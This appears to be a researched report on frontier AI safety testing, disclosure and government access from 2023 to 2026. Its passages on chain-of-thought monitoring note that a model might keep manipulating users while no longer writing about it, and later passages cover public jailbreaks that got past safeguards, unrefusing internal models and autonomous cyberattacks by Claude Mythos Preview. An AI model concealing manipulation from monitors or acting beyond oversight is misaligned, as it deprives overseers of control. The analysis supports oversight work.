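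OpenAI defended hiding the raw chain of thought from customers partly on safety grounds. If the chain of thought accurately reflects how the model reaches its answer, staff can search it for signs of problems such as the model manipulating a user. Training the model to keep its reasoning presentable could make this check less reliable, because the model might continue the manipulation but stop writing about it. OpenAI therefore wanted to avoid such training, but it didn't want to show customers the unpolished reasoning. It also cited "competitive advantage". Raw reasoning is particularly useful to rivals for distillation.

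The safety argument explains why ordinary users saw only a summary. It is a much weaker explanation for why independent researchers could not read the original under a confidentiality agreement. Competition probably explains that restriction better.

Without o1's full reasoning, researchers couldn't find the step that led to a wrong answer, check whether the summary was accurate, or look for the signs of manipulation that OpenAI wanted to monitor. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that tested o1 for deceptive behaviour, also had to rely on summaries. OpenAI charged programmers for the hidden reasoning by length, though they couldn't read it. Willison called this frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI warned some users who tried to get the model to reveal its reasoning that they could lose access.

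OpenAI wrote that it could not train "any policy compliance" onto the chain of thought, but also that it had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. These statements are hard to reconcile. *Deliberative Alignment*, a paper OpenAI published in December, offers an explanation. OpenAI first trained the model on examples of reasoning about the rules, then hid the reasoning from the automatic grader during later training so that the model would not be rewarded for making its reasoning look good. That may well have worked, but outsiders could not check without the raw chain of thought.

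### Bletchley and the first government tests

Governments had no legal right to see an unreleased model, so they first asked companies for access. In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government early or priority access to their models. That November he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. China signed the general declaration on the first day but is not listed among the governments in the second day's statement on testing.

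That statement is weaker than it is often said to be. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and the leading Western developers agreed that models should be tested before and after deployment, including for risks to national security. The participants expressed a "shared ambition" to work together on this. No company committed to handing over a model by a certain date, giving testers a certain depth of access or waiting for their results. The UK government nevertheless described, in its press release, a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies.

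By the following spring the arrangement seemed to be failing. The AI Safety Newsletter relayed a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with UK AISI before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving UK AISI time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* also says that three of the four main developers had failed to provide access, but it cites press reports, so it adds little independent confirmation. UK AISI's first evaluation results are consistent with these reports, since they covered models that were already public, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. UK AISI could, however, have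 tested other models without saying so.

Access improved in June 2024, when UK AISI tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with its American counterpart. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post on the launch, suggested that the institute had probably received only the shallowest kind of access, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. This is a fair inference, though it rests on Anthropic's silence. By April 2026 the institute was the only non-American government body with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

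The United States reached more specific agreements on August 29, 2024, when its own AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) signed one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. Each sets out how the institute would receive major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements were not legally binding.

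The companies also had political reasons to sign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) linked the timing to a growing push for regulation, including a contested bill in California. OpenAI opposed that bill and argued that the federal government should handle AI's national-security risks, so a federal agreement helped its case. But Anthropic had told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A wish to avoid regulation therefore explains why OpenAI signed better than it explains why Anthropic did.

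The two institutes ran their first parallel tests that October, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave Anthropic their findings before the model's launch on October 22 and published results four weeks later. The American team found that publicly known methods routinely got past the model's safeguards. The institutes published only the American results on biology, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024).

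Their second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, shows more clearly what outside testers could do at the time. *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024), from the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, covers hacking, biology and software development. For the hacking tests, each team put o1 in a simulated computer environment with ordinary security tools and gave it problems from hacking competitions or similar exercises. The American team let each model try each of 40 problems ten times, with up to 100 steps per attempt. o1 solved 45% of the problems at least once, and the best comparison model solved 35%. The British team used 47 problems, 32 of them private, which reduces the chance that they were in a model's training data. o1 solved 79% of the easier "technical non-expert" problems, compared with 90% for an earlier model, and 46% of the "apprentice" problems, tying with the best earlier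 model.

These results suggest a modest advance at most, and the testers presented them cautiously. They had limited time with an early version of o1 that often made mistakes when calling tools, so they had to adapt their software to it. That version also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public one. The testers spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined attacker could have got more out of the model. The institutes also said their findings were not a judgement on whether o1 was fit for release. OpenAI received the initial findings before launch, but no public document shows that they changed the model or its release date.

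National security was already part of these tests. Specialists from the NSA and the US civilian cybersecurity agency read records of o1's attempts and advised on how realistic the problems were. The institutes still published their methods, scores and reservations in detail.

### Reporting to Washington and classified tests

Besides asking for access, the Biden administration tried to require companies to provide information. Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any powerful general-purpose model they were training or planned to train with more than 10^26 computational operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights, who possessed them and how the model had performed in safety tests.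 In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports.

The order did not require companies to submit a model for testing or get permission before releasing it. It also gave the public no right to see the reports, so officials could have learned of a dangerous result without users hearing about it. The Commerce Department never completed its rule, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

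Biden's second instrument, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), made the US AI Safety Institute the main government contact for developers. Issued on October 24, it gave the institute 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests would cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act maliciously on their own or help to build other dangerous models.

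Other agencies would run classified tests alongside these. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, would do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. It was to evaluate a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, including versions trained further in ways that might bring out more ability. Classified testing is useful here because a tester checking whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon needs to compare its answers with the real design, which the Atomic Energy Act keeps secret.

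They also reduce what the public can learn. The White House told the agencies to share results with the institute and to report them to the president each year. It told the institute to give developers feedback on risks it had found. The testing instructions do not mention a public report. A classified annex covered other matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

The memorandum also treated American models as a target for espionage. It ordered a review of intelligence priorities to improve the detection of foreign threats to AI companies. It also told officials who screen foreign investments to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques or other knowledge of how to build powerful systems. The US government therefore had its own reason to want less published about training. OpenAI had stopped publishing training details a year and a half earlier, for reasons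 of competition and safety.

### The case for guarding weights and secrets

RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, made the fullest technical argument for this concern in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues explained that a model's weights are the product of all the computing, data and research that went into it, so a thief who copies them avoids nearly all of that cost.

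Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing employees to compromising the hardware supply chain, and defined five levels of protection. The first should stop amateurs, the second professional hackers looking for easy targets, the third criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and the fourth ordinary operations by the most capable states. The fifth should withstand a state that makes the theft a top priority. They thought no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would take years and help from the national-security agencies. Their more immediate recommendations included keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them.

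This advice applies to models whose weights the developer wants to keep private. A developer can follow it and still sell access to everyone, but it makes deep outside testing harder to arrange.

Leopold Aschenbrenner went much further in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that he published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He extrapolated from the growth in computing power and the improvement in training methods, and concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Many copies of such a system could make a decade of progress in a year or less. Whoever reached that point first might gain a decisive military advantage, so he wanted the United States to keep a lead over China. He also argued that a lead of a year or two, unlike one of a month or two, would leave time to solve safety problems.

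Aschenbrenner thought protecting training methods was more urgent than protecting model weights. He argued that a better method can be worth as much as ten or a hundred times more computing power, and that employees could leak it from memory. Theft of weights would become critical later, once models could work as automated researchers. He expected companies to fail to provide the necessary security and predicted that the government would take over the leading AI effort by 2027 or 2028.

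Three incidents gave some evidence that the laboratories had a security problem. In 2023 the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had meant only for approved researchers, leaked within about a week of its release. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese firms. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had read OpenAI employees' internal discussions in early 2023. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual. None of these cases shows a state stealing a frontier model's weights.

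Aschenbrenner's conclusion also assumes that secrecy would preserve the lead, although rivals had replicated GPT-2 and GPT-3 without stealing anything, and that the leader would use its lead to improve safety. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives the second assumption some support, since a team that knows it is far ahead can take full precautions and still win. But in the same model, danger grows with enmity between the teams, and a government that declares a race for military supremacy is likely to increase that enmity. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in being believed, because he had founded an investment firm that bet on rapid progress in AI.

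### An export rule for closed weights

On January 13, 2025, in the Biden administration's last week, the Commerce Department announced export controls on AI chips and the weights of certain closed AI models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). These would have been the first US export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

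The rule covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting order. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a company would need a licence to send such weights to any country, and officials would deny applications by default. The rule also covered some models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. An exception allowed certain transfers by companies based in the United States or a close ally.

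The rule exempted published weights and closed models less capable than the best open one. This fits the aim of denying a capability to rivals, but it left the most complete form of release unregulated. A developer that needed a licence to store its weights in a foreign data centre could have put the same weights on the internet without one. The licence requirement would not have stopped thieves either. In practice, the rule would have affected where American companies could run their best models and how well they had to guard them there. Companies could sell answers to foreign customers from servers in the United States without sending them the weights.

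Companies had 120 days to comply. On May 13, 2025, two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. The administration also complained of damage to diplomatic relations, though this complaint was probably more about the chip controls than the controls on model weights. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told his staff not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The department promised a formal notice and a replacement rule but gave no timetable, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted.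 No developer ever had to obtain a licence for its weights under the Biden rule.

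## 2025: DeepSeek, faster launches and testing recast as national security

On January 20, 2025, a week after the US government announced export controls on closed weights, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a strong reasoning model, online. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. R1 also showed users its full reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden in o1 partly to protect its advantage.

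### A smaller lead

Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most popular free app in Apple's store, according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. On January 27, the chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

American developers drew more measured conclusions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost, though not nearly as low as people claimed. Sam Altman of OpenAI told users in an online Q&A that his company would keep "less of a lead" than in previous years. In March OpenAI wrote to the White House that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Neither company is a neutral source on how close China was, because Amodei was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports, and OpenAI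 for lighter regulation and the freedom to train on copyrighted work.

Altman also said R1 would affect OpenAI's launches. On the evening of January 27 he called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and added, "we will pull up some releases". Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal* described this as a promise to fast-track models. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* includes a fuller, milder quotation, in which Altman went on to say that OpenAI was mostly excited to continue with its research roadmap.

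He didn't name the releases he meant. OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, four days later, but Altman had said in December that it would arrive around the end of January. Deep research, a tool that writes long reports from web sources, followed on February 2. It is a better candidate for a release that was moved up, because OpenAI published its system card only weeks afterwards. But OpenAI hadn't announced a launch date in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether it came early. The remark is good evidence of Altman's intentions, but only weak evidence that any launch date moved.

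R1's effect on disclosure is easier to document. In the same question session, Altman promised to show more of the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, with "credit to R1 for updating us". A week later OpenAI expanded the reasoning summaries in o3-mini, but it still withheld the raw text.

### Testing in days

On April 11 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the paper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called this "reckless", in a remark relayed by City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The model being tested was o3, which OpenAI launched on April 16.

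The report contrasted these few days with six months for GPT-4. That comparison probably exaggerates the change, because the six months ran from the end of GPT-4's training to its launch and included work to make the model safer. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days could miss such capabilities.

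Testers also complained about which versions of the models they were given. OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models on dangerous material, such as biology data, to see how much a determined attacker could get out of them. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, it had done so only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included a result from this kind of test for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Some tests used unfinished versions, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that these versions were nearly identical to the final ones and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

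OpenAI gave a technical reason for automating its tests in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the newspaper report. It said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Automated tests could keep up with this "faster cadence", and experts would still make slower "deep dives". This explains why each launch gets less attention than GPT-4 did, but not why OpenAI needed to launch so often. The sources in the newspaper report attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI, all American companies. None of the accounts of the shortened tests mentions pressure from the US government or a wish to stay ahead of China.

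### Late and missing system cards

Google, OpenAI and other developers had promised the Biden administration in July 2023 to publish a safety report with every major model more powerful than those already available. In Seoul in May 2024 they promised to disclose risk assessments and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in them. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, noted that the Seoul text let companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies were still expected to share those details with their home governments.

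Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson said on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch the next day that the card was missing because the release was "experimental". Google published the six-page card on April 16.

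Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) cites two explanations that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered in a thread on X. Google might not have finished its tests, or might have decided to publish results only when a model reached all users. The second explanation fits the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which Google promises one detailed technical report per model family, after general availability. Under that policy, a company can delay its report for as long as it calls a model a preview. Google was meanwhile offering this preview widely to American college students.

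A longer report followed in June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter from the campaign group PauseAI accusing Google of a breach of trust and asking it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent checks by UK AISI, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). Google didn't say when the checks took place, and Time magazine reported that the institute had received the model only after the March launch.

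OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a system card, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. This is consistent with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers frontier models but includes lesser updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. But OpenAI had published a card for GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 was better, scoring 21.4 percentage points higher on a software engineering test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. Without a card, outsiders couldn't check whether its dangerous abilities had grown too.

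Elon Musk's xAI, which had also signed the Seoul commitments, released Grok 4 on July 9 without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. The closest thing to a reply came from Dan Hendrycks, an outside safety adviser to xAI, who wrote that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. xAI published a system card in late August, about six weeks after the launch.

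These cases look like the result of commercial rivalry. The Seoul text had an exception that a company could have used to keep a dangerous finding from a foreign state, but none of the three publicly invoked it. They said that the report was on its way, that the model didn't need one, or that the tests had taken place. The Oxford researcher Sandra Wachter attributed the lapses to growing pressure to be first and dominant. National politics may have made them easier, since the Trump administration had revoked Biden's order on AI and Vice President JD Vance was calling for "pro-growth AI policies". Companies can break old safety pledges more easily when the government shows little interest in them, whether or not it is worried about China.

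### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework of April 15 also states when a rival's conduct could change OpenAI's safeguards. It sorts dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement into two levels. A "High" model makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and a "Critical" one opens a new route. OpenAI promises not to release a High model without sufficient safeguards, and to have safeguards for a Critical model while it is still being developed.

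The exception applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming the facts and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. Kahn and Nolan described the exception more loosely, saying OpenAI would consider shipping a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had done so first.

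The exception assumes that refusing a request does little good if people can get the same help from another model. That is reasonable when the other model is equally capable and open to everyone, but much less so when it is weaker or few people can use it. OpenAI judges which case applies. If OpenAI blocked 95% of dangerous cyber requests and a rival with a similar model blocked 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. If other developers followed the same rule, the least careful company would set the standard for the rest, though none would fall quite as low.

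Anthropic already had a similar provision. A footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its own safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Earlier versions of the policy had committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and Semafor reported that under it Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

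OpenAI's exception therefore depends on what a rival has released, while Anthropic's depends on how close the rival is. Anthropic's exception resembles the public-information case in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's precautions grow with its lead. A competitor can weaken Anthropic's commitment by catching up, even if that competitor is careful. Neither exception depends on the rival's nationality, so a Chinese or an American company could trigger either one.

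### New names for the government testers

Governments' actions showed state rivalry much more clearly. In February 2025 Britain and the United States both refused to sign a declaration on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI at a summit in Paris. Days later, on February 14, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had been testing models for hacking and biology risks since 2024, so the renaming affected how ministers described the tests more than the tests themselves.

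The United States made a larger change in June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censoring and regulating innovators. CAISI would remain industry's main government contact for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

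Much of this came from Biden's memorandum of October 2024. But Biden had also asked for tests of whether models act maliciously on their own, which the new list of examples omits. In his statement, Lutnick mentioned "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems, which CAISI was to examine for backdoors and foreign influence. CAISI was also to assess the state of international competition in AI, resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American products and help secure American dominance of technical standards. An office that tests American models for danger now also had to promote them abroad. These tasks can conflict, because publishing a finding that an American model is dangerous would help its foreign competitors.

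The statement doesn't say whether CAISI should publish its results or keep them secret. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, *Winning the Race*, calls for CAISI to evaluate American frontier models for national-security risks in partnership with their developers, but that passage doesn't mention publication. The plan also calls for CAISI to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of how far Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions, and CAISI published tests of DeepSeek's models that autumn. The plan is a statement of policy and gave CAISI no power to demand a model or delay a launch.

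### gpt-oss and the case for openness

The same plan encouraged developers to release open weights, citing the "geostrategic value" of models that could become the standard for business and research worldwide. It left the decision to each company. Thirteen days later, on August 5, OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Its essay that day, *Open weights and AI for all*, made the argument about soft power, and Altman said he hoped the world would build on AI "created in the United States, based on democratic values".

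The Action Plan can't have caused the release, because Altman had announced an open model in March. R1 may well have been one of the causes. In the question session after R1's launch, Altman said that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" on open models, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed and that the matter wasn't a top priority. Commercial and national motives are hard to separate here, because when a programmer in Jakarta builds a product on a Chinese model, OpenAI loses a customer and the United States loses influence.

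OpenAI postponed the gpt-oss launch twice rather than rush it to keep up with rivals. In July, Altman explained that the company needed more safety tests because weights "can't be pulled back". OpenAI's framework recommends that testers train a model further if the company plans to release its weights. Its researchers did this with the larger gpt-oss model, trying to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the further-trained model was still weaker than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High level.

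They also compared it with open models that were already available, including DeepSeek's, and found at most a small increase in biological ability. This matters for the decision to release because once a Chinese developer has published a capable model, an American company can publish a similar one and add little new danger. Each open release therefore makes the next one easier to justify. The reasoning is sound for any single release, but it takes earlier releases as given.

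OpenAI published gpt-oss's weights and let users read its raw reasoning, but it did not release the training data. It still hid the raw reasoning of its paid models.

### Models used only inside the company

R1 made Altman want to release models sooner. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025 by Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, mostly at the evaluator Apollo Research, predicts that competition could eventually lead companies to hold models back. A company with a model good enough to do the work of AI researchers may gain more by using it to speed up its own research than by selling access. Selling access would also let rivals use the model, and even publishing its test scores would show them how far ahead the company was. A company that expected the first to reach human-level AI to win the whole market would have good reason to keep its best model internal and secret.

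Stix and colleagues admit that their evidence is thin, since companies disclose little. Besides the wait before GPT-4's launch, they point out that OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 but made it public only in 2024. An Anthropic employee claimed that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. These delays show that companies can hold a model for a long time without the public knowing what it can do, but not that they do so for competitive reasons. Stix and colleagues attribute the Voice Engine delay to caution.

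Their argument about scrutiny doesn't depend on the motive. Customers, journalists and outside testers find faults in a released model, and the company has a reputation to protect. Inside the company, staff may use a version that never refuses a request. This version may also have access to the company's computing power and secret methods, and permission to change the code that trains its successor. If nobody has tested it thoroughly beforehand, the company may discover a dangerous ability only when something goes wrong. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* adds that choices about internal use shape the models the public gets later.

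OpenAI's framework addressed part of this in the same month. It covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and it requires safeguards against misbehavior before OpenAI makes large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber abilities. But OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments", and may redact them to protect its intellectual property. Even employees may struggle to check whether OpenAI follows such rules. A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had done it.

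CAISI might not have seen such a model either. Lutnick described its task as testing "commercial AI systems", and a model that a company never sells barely fits that description, if at all. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies write a system card before using a powerful model internally and share it with selected officials, perhaps in return for energy supplies and help with security. The government would then know about the most capable models, but the public might not.

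## January–May 2026: Claude Mythos Preview is held back

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks, as its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He published the statement on February 26, as the company's relationship with the government was breaking down. The resulting mistrust affected how the government handled Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview.

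The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Some defence officials concluded that the military might not be able to rely on the company when it needed to, which Anthropic denied. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually keeps for foreign adversaries, and President Trump told agencies to stop using its technology. Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, but that both claim their contracts respect the same two limits. If their contracts do respect those limits, the Pentagon may have objected more to Anthropic's insistence on setting them than to the limits themselves.

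On March 26, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, paused the supply-chain-risk designation (Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic*, 2026). But on April 8 an appeals court in Washington left the Pentagon's own declaration in force while it reviewed the case (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic could therefore work with civilian agencies but could not win Pentagon contracts. In August Lin ruled the designation unlawful, noting that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after making it, which didn't fit a genuine fear of sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

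### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, the day before the appeals court's decision, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to the company, the model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

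Anthropic described three cases in which the software's maintainers had already repaired the flaws. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

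Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, because it expected other developers, some of them less careful, to have similar models soon. It named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave more than 40 other organisations access without naming them. It promised them all up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

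The company also published a 244-page system card. This was its first for a model it wasn't selling to the public, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It released technical details only for flaws that maintainers had patched. For many of the others it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can work back from the string to the document, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. This let Anthropic prove later what it had known without helping attackers in the meantime. Until then, outsiders had to take the number and seriousness of most of the flaws on trust. Anthropic promised a public report on the project within 90 days, by July 6.

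### The British test

Six days after the announcement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first detailed outside evidence, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The evaluation covers two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any tasks at that level.

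The second test, called "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

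Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18, only a little further than Opus 4.6 usually got. Its overall average was much higher mainly because it sometimes got past the point where other attempts stalled. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 10 is about 7% to 65%. But an attacker may need only one success, and at a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one (1 − 0.7^5).

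A real attacker might not get five attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems there, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with the equipment itself.

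Two days after the results came out, the British government sent business leaders an open letter about the increased risk and how to respond to it (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). Few other governments could have done the same.

### Who had access

Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos Preview. Only Germany's said it was talking to Anthropic, but it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, wouldn't say whether it had access.

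Holding the model back also weakened the EU's legal position. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that Anthropic would have had binding duties if it had put the model on the European market. But EU guidelines count some internal uses as a market release, such as when a company needs the model to provide a service in Europe. The Commission said it was studying how its laws applied.

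By May 11, OpenAI was discussing access to its own new cyber model with the European Commission (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Commission officials were due in San Francisco on May 28 to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos (Bloomberg Government, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). ENISA then waited more than three months. During that time the two sides argued over the type and scope of access, and in the summer the White House restricted foreign use of Anthropic's models. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that ENISA began testing in September with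 Mythos 5, not the newer Mythos 5.1.

Access inside the US government was almost as uneven. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview by mid-April. At the time, the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was telling a court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. The sources did not make clear what the NSA used the model for. Other organisations mostly used it to search their own networks for flaws. The NSA could conceivably have used it offensively, but there is no public evidence that it did.

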